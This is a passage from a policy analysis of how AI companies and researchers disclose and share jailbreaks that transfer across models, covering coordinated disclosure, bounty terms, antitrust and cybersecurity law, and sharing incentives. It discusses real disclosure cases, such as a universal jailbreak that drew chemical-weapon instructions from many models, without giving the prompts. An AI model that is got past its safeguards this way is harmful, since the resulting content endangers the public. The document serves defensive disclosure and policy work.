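The US government began encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) in 1998, and banks formed theirs the following year. ISACs give security staff a private place to ask whether others have seen the same attack. This was useful in 2012 and 2013, when attackers flooded the websites of one American bank after another with traffic, because banks that had already been attacked could tell the others what to expect. Such cases suggest that sharing helps when the same attackers move between similar targets, which is also when information about transferable jailbreaks would be most useful. But it is hard to measure how many attacks an ISAC prevents, and the banks were not testing whether a defence that failed at one would fail at another.

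Automated sharing is easier to measure and has a worse record. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme lets organisations exchange indicators, such as malicious internet addresses, directly between computers. In September 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of participants had fallen by 56%, from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, so the average per participant fell by about 84%.

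The inspector general attributed much of the decline to one federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. In an earlier report, the inspector general had criticised the quality of the information, which often lacked the context recipients needed to act on it.

An exchange between AI companies would be even more vulnerable to the loss of one member. If one of six companies leaves, nobody can update ten of the 30 entries in their transfer matrix. Contributors need a reason to stay. A private report showing which attacks reported by rivals work on their own system might be a better reason than another feed of addresses. An attack that a company can test on its own system also comes with more context than an indicator alone.

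*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries on features such as their purpose, who reports and to whom, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, and what happens afterwards. It discusses how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together, and how a system run by a regulator differs from one run by an agency without regulatory powers. For jailbreaks, this suggests a legal duty to report serious harm alongside a voluntary route for attacks that have harmed nobody.

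Who receives the reports matters especially when reporting is voluntary. NASA, whose aviation reporting system was the model for SAFE, removes identifying details before sharing reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilots report them promptly. The British institute's position is somewhat like NASA's, since it studies AI systems but doesn't regulate them.

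The US centre is in a more awkward position because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the directive that took Fable 5 offline. A company that reports a new jailbreak of its own model to the centre has to consider whether the department might take that model offline too. The department could promise in writing not to use voluntary reports to restrict a model. That might help, but officials would want an exception for emergencies, and companies might fear that any serious jailbreak would count as one.

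NASA warns users of its aviation database that voluntary reports do not show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Even a well-designed reporting system for jailbreaks would have the same limitation.

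## Obstacles to disclosing attacks that work on several systems

Many people who find jailbreaks don't work for the companies whose systems they break. When an attack works on several systems, the finder has to decide which companies to tell, how much to tell them, and when to publish. Software security has an established procedure for these decisions, but it doesn't suit jailbreaks well.

### How disclosure works in software

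In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the maker first and publishes only after the maker has had time to repair it. CERT/CC, in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, divides the process into six phases:

1. Discovery: a researcher finds a flaw.
2. Reporting: the researcher tells the maker, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. Validation and prioritisation: the recipient checks the report and decides how urgent it is.
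4. Remediation: the maker develops and tests a patch or another remedy.
5. Public awareness: those involved publish the flaw and the remedy.
6. Deployment: the product's users install the remedy.

The period of secrecy before publication is called an embargo. Much of the security community allows 90 days, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*. FIRST, the association that hosts EPSS, recommends an embargo but no fixed length. Its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% published everything at once.

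Flaws that affect several makers' products are harder to handle. One of FIRST's examples is httpoxy, a flaw in how web servers pass information to other programs. Somebody found it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated how it affected similar products until 2016, when a working attack turned up in real use. The investigation led to 14 CVE numbers.

CERT/CC warns in *Multiparty CVD* that a coordinator who tries to tell every maker at once is almost certain to miss somebody or to keep some makers waiting for the others. In a working draft, NTIA (2015), a US telecommunications agency, noted that makers feel pressure to wait for the slowest, because anyone who fixes a flaw early may not hear about the next one. The draft also describes silent leaks, in which attackers learn of a flaw while everyone else believes the embargo is holding. It rates these as worse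 than public leaks, presumably because defenders see no reason to hurry.

### What changes for a transferable jailbreak

Software makers can often tell whether a vulnerability affects them by checking which components they use. No similar check exists for a jailbreak, so somebody has to try it on each system, which usually violates the company's usage policy.

It is also hard to say when a jailbreak has been fixed. A patch normally closes a software flaw, but a new filter may only make a jailbreak work less often, and a reworded version may get past the filter. 0DIN (2025) lists one jailbreak as working on 18 models from nine makers. 0DIN dates its disclosure to March 2025 and its publication to November, but the list includes Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out well after March. Telling the makers evidently did not protect all their later models. A coordinator could end the embargo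 at a measurable point, for example when an agreed set of rewordings succeeds less than 1% of the time on every affected system.

FIRST warns that publishing a fix can reveal the same flaw in other companies' products. This is a serious problem for software that people install, because attackers can compare the old version with the new one. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can add a filter without anyone seeing the change, which exposes its rivals much less than announcing the fix would. But then neither the rivals nor whoever found the flaw will learn that a fix exists.

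Many companies don't accept reports of jailbreaks. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, although the figure was only 8% among companies that develop models. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them, compared with 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injections.

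Companies gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google argued in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may not be feasible to prevent fully. The first argument makes sense if the aim is to protect customers' accounts, but if a jailbreak produces a forbidden answer about a weapon, the likely victims are people other than the user.

### A coordinator's attempt

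CERT/CC has tried the procedure for disclosing software vulnerabilities on jailbreaks at least once, in spring 2025, when it handled two that worked on many chatbots with almost identical wording. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by one and seven by the other, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, which it lists for Grok, on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17. Only DeepSeek has a statement in the note, which calls the attack a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. DeepSeek is listed as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, even though CERT/CC names it among the affected services. CERT/CC lists no statement from the other six companies but writes in its summary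 that various vendors have responded and changed their services, so readers can't tell which systems are still vulnerable.

The case shows that a coordinator can reach several competing companies within weeks, but not that those companies will cooperate. It is also little help in estimating transfer, because the notice lists the services that failed but not the number of attempts or any services that resisted the attack.

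### A researcher's attempt

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, had to report a universal jailbreak without a coordinator. He found it in September 2025 while working on another project, and within about three days he had confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models he tried. He began reporting it that month through official channels, or through personal contacts where he could find no official channel.

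*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes an attempt to report a jailbreak to SpaceXAI, whose bounty programme directs reports about model behaviour to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed screenshots to that address, including redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Grok models later resisted the jailbreak much better, but nobody has confirmed whether his report was the reason.

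Almost a year after the first reports, some developers had fixed the weakness and others had released new models that still had it. Barton-Cooper tested 23 models from seven companies, and 19 gave at least one fully harmful answer. Grok 4.5 gave only one, so the count alone overstates how well the attack worked on the most resistant models. The case is also atypical, since an attack that worked on only one model would not have taken this much effort to report.

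The independent researcher never published the prompt or an explanation of how its parts fit together. He sent it to the developers he could reach and offered a fuller account to AI safety institutes and other affected companies. He published the results for each model, although he worried that they would show attackers which systems to try. He had to decide alone how much to reveal, with no agreed rule about what was safe.

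The bounty programmes that accept jailbreaks restrict what participants can disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to the terms quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's agreement forbids disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's express consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A participant whose jailbreak also works on a rival's system may therefore have no clear right to warn the rival.

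Since the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic has run an unpaid channel with less restrictive terms for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. If a company can safely allow this for hacking, the main reason to forbid it for biological weapons would be that a leak could do more harm. That would justify withholding the prompt from the public, but not from another company whose model has the same weakness.

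### Proposals for a better system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to start with changes they can make alone. They say non-disclosure agreements should keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The agreements should also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers. Companies should accept reports all year, publish their criteria for judging severity, and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They should also share jailbreak data regularly, and the public should know how much they use the Frontier Model Forum's channel.

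For the medium term, the two propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check the identity of submitters, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, and notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty funded by the companies. It would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are, and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. Those figures wouldn't include transfer rates, but the clearinghouse could produce such rates if it also acted as a neutral tester.

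Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself, so both could gain from paid and open reporting. But their complaint about fragmented channels has independent support. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and there was little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors.

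After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one submission into a standard report for many recipients. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether somebody could misuse the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30.

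The tool then suggests recipients based on the systems named, and the reporter chooses among developers, coordinators and public databases. Developers can receive the full technical details, while databases receive only what is safe to publish. The tool saves work when the finder knows which systems are affected. If the finder tested the attack on only one system, the report will name only that one, and someone else still has to test the rest.

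Longpre and colleagues also call for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others. But many of these policies exclude jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the promise covers researchers who test for them. One company's promise also doesn't bind another, which matters to a researcher who has to try the same attack on five systems.

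Google disputes the need for jailbreak programmes. It says fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and points users to the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also tried the two tools, a thumbs-down button that gives no acknowledgement and a legal complaint form with no commitment to act. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works.

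Each side is partly right about repair. Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique within weeks, but its new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often. That trade-off is a reason to respond to reports carefully, but not a reason to refuse them.

Like any store of unrepaired flaws, the clearinghouse would be a target for theft. Longpre and colleagues avoided this risk by designing FLARE-AI not to store reports, but the clearinghouse would need to keep working attacks to grade them, manage embargoes and check repairs. It could limit the damage by deleting each attack once the affected companies had repaired the flaws it exploits, but it could not then test the attack on new models.

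Neither design adds people to read the reports. FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, but the team that handles them on VINCE already has too few analysts, according to Moussouris. Some researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted feared that slightly reworded versions of one attack could flood the system. They suggested matching reports by meaning instead of exact text. FLARE-AI is too new for there to be evidence that it leads to faster repairs or more reports.

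### When a warning helps attackers

A warning lets companies repair their systems, but it also creates more people who could leak the attack. Suppose attackers have a chance d each week of finding the attack themselves, and each of n recipients has a chance q each week of leaking it. If a system stays vulnerable for T weeks, the expected number of weeks in which attackers have the attack and can still use it is

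E = Σ (from t = 1 to T) of [1 − ((1 − d)(1 − q)ⁿ)ᵗ]

The term raised to the power t is the chance that attackers neither find nor receive the attack in a given week. Without a warning, n is zero and the system stays vulnerable for the whole period, which is a year here. The numbers in the table are invented, with q set at 0.2%.

| Recipients | Time to repair | Weekly chance of independent discovery | Exposed weeks without a warning | Exposed weeks with a warning |
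|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 weeks | 1% | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 8 weeks | 1% | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | No repair that year | 1% | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 8 weeks | 0.05% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 8 weeks | 0.05% | 0.7 | 2.8 |

When companies repair their systems quickly, warning five of them helps whether or not attackers would probably find the attack anyway. Warning 50 is worthwhile if attackers probably would, but otherwise does more harm than good. If no company acts on a warning, it only adds the risk of a leak. Partial repairs fall somewhere between these cases. The calculation leaves out differences in how dangerous the systems are.

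These figures are for one system, so the total grows with the number of systems the attack works on. If it works on five, saying nothing leads to a total of about 59 exposed weeks in the first case, and warning all five companies reduces this to about three. Warning only one leaves about 55, because the other four systems stay open to the attack all year. When an attack transfers widely, warning one company is therefore much less useful than warning all of them, and a single leak exposes every unrepaired system.

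FAR.AI's results give a rough idea of how likely others are to discover an attack independently. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 were so easy to find that keeping any one of them secret, or fixing just one, does little to protect that system. Secrecy is much more worthwhile for an attack that works on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. In one case of independent discovery, another jailbreaker published a prompt based on ideas similar to Barton-Cooper's.

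If a coordinator tests all 50 systems itself, it can send the attack only to the five companies whose systems fail, which reduces the number of recipients without leaving anyone vulnerable. It can also warn the rest without giving details. For example, FIRST describes how the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced on 28 April 2016 that fixes for serious flaws would arrive on 3 May. The announcement gave users time to prepare while revealing very little to attackers.

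Commercial threat feeds increase the number of recipients of attack details. 0DIN sells its customers full prompts with variants, along with signatures for detecting them. This helps customers test their own systems, but each additional customer raises the risk of a leak, and customers who only use somebody else's model can't fix that model.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. A warning lets the developer protect its own online service and next release, but copies already downloaded stay vulnerable permanently, so an embargo on the attack has no natural end. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, for example, succeeded on at least 98% of the test requests to four open-weight models with reasoning switched off. How much this matters depends on the marginal risk of publishing the attack. That risk is small if the model already gives the same help when asked plainly or in response to many public jailbreaks.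 But if a very capable open model otherwise resists, there may never be a safe time to publish the full prompt.

### Privacy and confidentiality inside companies

To estimate transfer from a random sample of attacks, companies would have to draw the sample from their logs, which contain users' conversations. Some of the sampled users will be novelists, security researchers or others whom a filter flagged by mistake. Even a real attacker's conversation may contain other people's names or private documents.

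Estimating transfer requires the attack, but usually not the identity of its writer. A company could replace personal details with invented ones, rerun the edited attack on its own system to check that it still works, and share only that version. It should also report how many attacks stopped working after editing, since leaving them out could bias the sample. Long conversations would be harder to clean than single prompts. Longpre and colleagues built an automatic scan for personal information into FLARE-AI, but it protects people named in an outsider's report rather than users in a company's logs. Finding out whether the same person attacks several companies is more intrusive because it requires linking accounts.

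Outside evaluators also need information from company staff, such as which filters were active during a test, but staff may be unsure what they are allowed to say. A company could avoid much of this uncertainty by giving staff a written list of what they may tell evaluators without asking permission. System versions, filter settings and test results would cover most of the information needed to estimate transfer.

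## Antitrust law, liability and commercial rivalry

Antitrust law limits what rivals can tell each other and agree on, so staff who are allowed to give test results to an outside evaluator may not be allowed to give them to a competitor. A company also has to consider whether the information could later appear in a lawsuit or an investigation, and whether sharing it would help a rival more than it helps the company.

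### What competitors may exchange

US law has no general ban on competitors exchanging information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, usually apply the rule of reason, which means comparing competition under an agreement with competition without it. Their 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* is the most relevant guidance. The agencies ask whether an exchange makes companies more able or more inclined to raise prices, or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation.

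Sharing information about prices, costs, output and strategic plans carries the most antitrust risk, because rivals who know these things about each other can coordinate more easily. Information about current operations and future plans is riskier than information about the past. Technical threat data is usually safer because it is little use for setting prices. For example, a company would use the signature of a malicious file to block an attack. The agencies concluded that properly designed sharing of such data is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

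By 2014 the Justice Department had reviewed only one arrangement of this kind. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked whether energy companies could share good security practices and information about vulnerabilities, and perhaps later information about attacks in progress. The plan barred discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation, and the department said it did not intend to take action against the plan. In a 1998 letter about repairing the Year 2000 computer bug, the department warned that it would be concerned if companies used such a programme to exchange prices or agree not to deal with certain suppliers.

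Neither agency has ruled on the cases in this table, so the risk levels are inferences from the 2014 statement.

| Exchange between AI companies | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a jailbreak and the system version it worked on | Low | It is technical, and recipients use it for repairs |
| One combined transfer rate for the whole group | Low | It reveals little about any single company |
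| A transfer matrix that names each company, for members only | Moderate | Members learn how their safeguards rank |
| Launch dates and planned features of unreleased systems | High | These are future product plans |
| An agreement to ban the same customer or reseller | High | It is a joint refusal to deal |
| An agreement to delay releases until everyone has fixed a jailbreak | High | It restricts output |

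The matrix is the hardest of these to judge. Safeguards are part of a product's quality, and a company that learns privately that its rivals' systems are no safer may feel less pressure to improve its own. Publishing the matrix would increase that pressure, because customers could choose the safer system. This would reduce the antitrust risk but also help attackers. Giving each company only its own results and the group average would largely avoid both problems.

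An attack sample can also accidentally include sensitive information. A conversation from the logs might name a business customer or reveal that a company is testing an unreleased model. Removing such details would reduce the antitrust risk and protect users' privacy.

Agreements to delay releases carry much more risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a coordinated slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Existing legal protections for joint research cover such agreements only in part. Each company can still delay its own release after hearing about a jailbreak if it decides alone. A disclosure embargo is also an agreement about timing, but it is easier to defend than a joint delay because it postpones only the publication of an attack and leaves each company free to repair and release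 its products whenever it likes.

### The guidance in force

The 2014 statement still seems to reflect the government's policy, but it relied heavily on general guidelines for collaboration between competitors that the agencies issued in 2000 and the Biden administration withdrew in December 2024. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* reports that the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were still working on them in July.

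FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the withdrawal of the guidelines had left millions of businesses "in the dark". The biggest AI companies probably lost less than most, because the guidelines' safety zone covered only collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum almost certainly hold more than that.

In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet with any leading AI laboratory that had a concern, but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

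A company that wants more certainty can ask the department for a business review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The Forum could request a letter for a narrow programme in which members submit random samples of attacks, a neutral tester runs them, and nobody discusses prices or future releases. This would closely resemble the energy institute's plan, which the department accepted in a business review letter in 2000.

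Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that agency guidance governs only how the agencies use their own discretion. Private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue despite such a letter, although courts might find it persuasive.

EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows some whose benefits outweigh the harm, if consumers get a fair share of those benefits and the restrictions go no further than necessary. An exchange of attack samples would probably pass this test more easily than a joint delay. The general attitude of the EU's top enforcer in September 2026, reported in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, suggests little sympathy for a coordinated slowdown.

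### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Companies get stronger protection if their exchange falls under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA). The Act covers companies that share information about cyber threats with the government or with each other. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment of business information given to the government, protection of attorney-client privilege, and priority over conflicting state laws. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that companies must follow the Act's strict limits, which are meant to protect privacy and civil liberties, to receive these protections.

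The liability protection covers the act of sharing, so nobody should be able to sue a company merely for telling its rivals about a jailbreak. A person injured with the help of the jailbroken system could presumably still sue the developer over the injury.

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years and has since extended it only for short periods. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, and the deal that ended the shutdown extended it to the end of January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026, which applied retroactively to the original expiry date. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports a further stopgap. According to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026), the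 protections now last until 11 December 2026, so the Act was still in force on 5 December.

Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the Act to 2035. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants a renewal to address his concerns about free speech. Industry groups told Congress in July that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the Act's protections.

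The effect of the lapses is unclear. During the first lapse, Mayer Brown wrote that information already shared remained protected, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the effect on sharing seemed limited. The retroactive extension then protected companies that had kept sharing, but they could not have counted on it. Such uncertainty could harm new programmes more than established ones, which can continue out of habit, because a lawyer who has to approve a new programme may prefer to wait.

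### Whether a jailbreak is a cyber threat indicator

The Act protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an indicator as information necessary to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. Taken alone, this definition seems to cover a jailbreak, which is a method of defeating safeguards.

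The difficulty is that the purpose of sharing must be to protect against a cybersecurity threat. Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) defines such a threat as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the information on it. The definition excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service".

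| Information | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt injection that makes an agent leak confidential files | Almost certainly | The attack harms the confidentiality of information |
| A jailbreak that gets help with hacking | Probably | The hacking is a threat, though usually to somebody else's system |
| A jailbreak that gets instructions for a nerve agent | Doubtful | The danger is to people, and the AI system still works normally |
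| A record that an attack failed on a second system | Doubtful | Nobody needs it to describe or identify the attack |

In computer security, harm to a system's integrity normally means unauthorised changes to data or programs. A lawyer could argue that every jailbreak qualifies because the system does something its owner has forbidden, but that stretches the term. Even if the argument succeeded, the exclusion for consumer terms could remove many cases. Somebody who jailbreaks a chatbot from a consumer account may have broken only the terms of service. The same prompt sent through a business account might not fall under the exclusion, because the customer has a commercial contract.

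The last row matters most for estimating transfer. A company could share 200 successful attacks with some confidence that many of them qualify, but calculating a transfer rate also requires data on the attacks that failed. A table of outcomes might qualify as part of a description of how far a vulnerability extends, though a cautious lawyer would not rely on that interpretation.

The 2014 statement suggests that the exchange would pass the rule of reason even if the exemption doesn't cover it. Without the exemption, the companies would mainly lose certainty and the protection against other kinds of lawsuit. Congress could remove most of the doubt when it renews the Act by adding attacks on an AI system's safeguards, and the results of testing them, to the definition.

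### ANCHOR-CI and the protection it lacks

Legal protection also affects what companies will discuss in meetings with the government. For years the main forum for these meetings was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security dismantled in 2025. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says CIPAC protected participants from liability, so executives could discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure.

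In mid-2026 the department created a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), but the filing that established it left out these protections. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health industry's sharing centre, objected that companies had relied on the protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities.

ANCHOR-CI could still be useful for AI. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council, including one for industries that don't fit the traditional sectors or that span several. AI matches that description, although it is not an official critical infrastructure sector. Council members could agree on a common judging rule or a form for recording attacks without describing any incidents. The council would be a poor place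 to discuss which attacks currently work, at least until members know what protection they have. The framework's initial term is only two years, so companies may also hesitate to build a long-running collection around it.

### Sharing against model copying

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum about a commercial threat called adversarial distillation. This is when somebody trains a competing model on another company's answers without permission. The companies aimed to detect and stop attempts and to identify who was responsible. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

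People familiar with the effort said the companies were sharing only limited information because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Asked about the arrangement, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to judge it but said his team monitored collaboration in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

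The companies had good reason to be unsure. Account details and suspicious patterns of requests resemble ordinary threat data, but here the suspected attackers are also competitors that offer cheaper models. If three large companies then agreed not to serve a particular rival, the exchange would look like part of a joint refusal to deal. The 2015 Act may not protect them, because the copying may violate little more than terms of service.

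The companies were willing to share information about copying, even though sharing jailbreaks should be legally safer. Their commercial interests probably explain why. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person familiar with the findings. Each company loses money when an outsider copies its model, and it can report a suspected copier without revealing a weakness in its safeguards. Much of the possible harm from a jailbreak falls on the public, and a company that reports one admits that its safeguards failed.

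The April arrangement is therefore weak evidence that companies would share jailbreaks as readily. It does suggest that legal uncertainty limits sharing without preventing it, at least when companies expect to gain enough. Outsiders cannot compare the two efforts because the Forum has not published how many jailbreaks its members share.

Information about copying could also improve estimates of transfer. Experiments by Angell and colleagues suggest that distillation makes attacks transfer more often. If so, a company that knows which models were trained on its own model's answers also knows which models attackers might use to practise attacks on it.

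### When sharing pays

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that choose how much to spend on security. When companies share information, each can reach the same level of security for less money, so each spends less, although total security can still rise. But a company does better still if it receives the others' information and contributes none. Without a reward for contributing, companies try to free ride and the exchange breaks down.

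Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, modeled companies that compete for customers and suffer harm, such as bad publicity, if shared information leaks. They found that more sharing leads to more spending on security, and vice versa. Sharing is more valuable in their model when the companies' products are close substitutes, and larger companies gain more from it.

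The two models differ on whether sharing reduces security spending, and either result could hold for AI. If customers choose systems partly for their security, a company has a reason to build on what it learns from others. Businesses that give AI agents access to their email may well care about prompt injection. But few people choose a chatbot for its resistance to questions about nerve agents, so for jailbreaks of that kind a company might use what others share to save money on its own testing, which would leave fewer new attacks in the pool.

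A simple example with invented numbers shows how the transfer rate enters the decision. Suppose companies A and B each find one serious attack a month on their own systems. If the attack also works on the other system and nobody warns its owner, the owner loses L = $5 million. Sharing an attack costs the sender c = $2 million in legal work, risk of a leak and embarrassment. With a transfer rate T of 60% in both directions, a warning saves the recipient on average

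T × L = 0.6 × $5 million = $3 million

The table gives each company's monthly gain or loss compared with no sharing at all.

| | B shares | B does not share |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gains $1m, B gains $1m | A loses $2m, B gains $3m |
| A does not share | A gains $3m, B loses $2m | No change |

Both companies gain if both share. But whatever B does, A is $2 million better off keeping its attack secret, and the same is true for B. If they decide only once, each has a reason to share nothing.

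Repeated sharing can solve this problem if B stops sharing as soon as A does. Let δ be the chance each month that the exchange continues for another month. If both companies keep sharing, A can expect to gain (TL − c) / (1 − δ) in total. If A withholds its attack, it gains TL once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good for A if

δ ≥ c / (T × L)

which here means a chance of at least two thirds. At a transfer rate of 50% the exchange would have to be 80% likely to continue, and at 40% or below sharing would bring no gain even if it were certain to continue. The companies therefore need to know the transfer rate to decide whether sharing is worthwhile, but can't measure it well until they share. One modest test by a neutral tester would help them out of this circle.

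The threat to stop sharing works only if B can tell that A is withholding attacks, and A can always say that it found nothing that month. A host could check this by asking for random samples from the logs, or by comparing members' reports with public tests. If a test like FAR.AI's found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in a company's system, the company would have trouble explaining why it had none to report.

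Unequal safeguards create a different problem. Suppose attacks transfer from A to B 20% of the time and from B to A 80% of the time, as in the first invented example, where B was the more robust system. B's warning saves A $4 million, while A's saves B only $1 million. If both share, A has a net gain of $2 million and B a net loss of $1 million, so B would refuse even if it trusted A completely. This kind of asymmetry appeared in the Gray Swan competition. The companies with the best safeguards may have the least to gain from an exchange, although the attacks that succeed against their systems are the most useful to everyone else.

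A could pay B $1.5 million a month, which would leave each $500,000 better off. An exchange could do something similar by charging lower fees to members who share attacks that prove useful to others. If clearer law and a secure host cut the cost of sharing from $2 million to $500,000, A would gain $3.5 million and B $500,000 without any payment between them, although each would still be tempted to free ride.

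The calculation counts only the companies' own losses. If a jailbreak would cause the public $50 million of harm but cost the company that failed to stop it only $1 million, a warning at a 60% transfer rate would save that company an average of $600,000. Sending the warning would cost $2 million, so the two companies would have no financial reason to share, even though it would prevent an average of $30 million of public harm. This gap between private and public savings is the best economic argument for government support or a duty to warn.

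### What disclosure can now cost

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. AI companies had new reasons for these fears in 2026.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 followed a report to the government by Amazon, which develops competing models. A company deciding whether to send rivals a serious jailbreak of its own model now has to consider that they might pass it on to others, including the government. The 2015 Act would not have removed this risk, because the government used an export control directive, which did not require a lawsuit.

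A reasonable rule for an exchange would let members alert the government when they see a serious danger, but require them to tell the affected company at the same time and to include in the alert what is known about other systems. Officials would then be less likely to blame one company for a weakness that several share. Forbidding members from passing reports to officials would be a bad rule, since a government should hear about a real emergency.

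The second reason is the FTC's inquiry into whether Anthropic and OpenAI violated consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC's subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Because the FTC also enforces antitrust law, it could reassure companies about sharing, but it is currently investigating how two of them handled safety.

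A transfer matrix could become awkward evidence in an inquiry like this. It might show that a company knew on a certain date that a rival's jailbreak worked on its system and left the weakness unfixed for three months. Some lawyers would therefore advise against running the test. Following that advice would make customers less safe, and it could backfire, because outsiders often find the same weaknesses. The record could also help a company by showing that it fixed the weakness within a week. Regulators could encourage testing by counting quick repairs in a company's favour.

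### Protection and accountability

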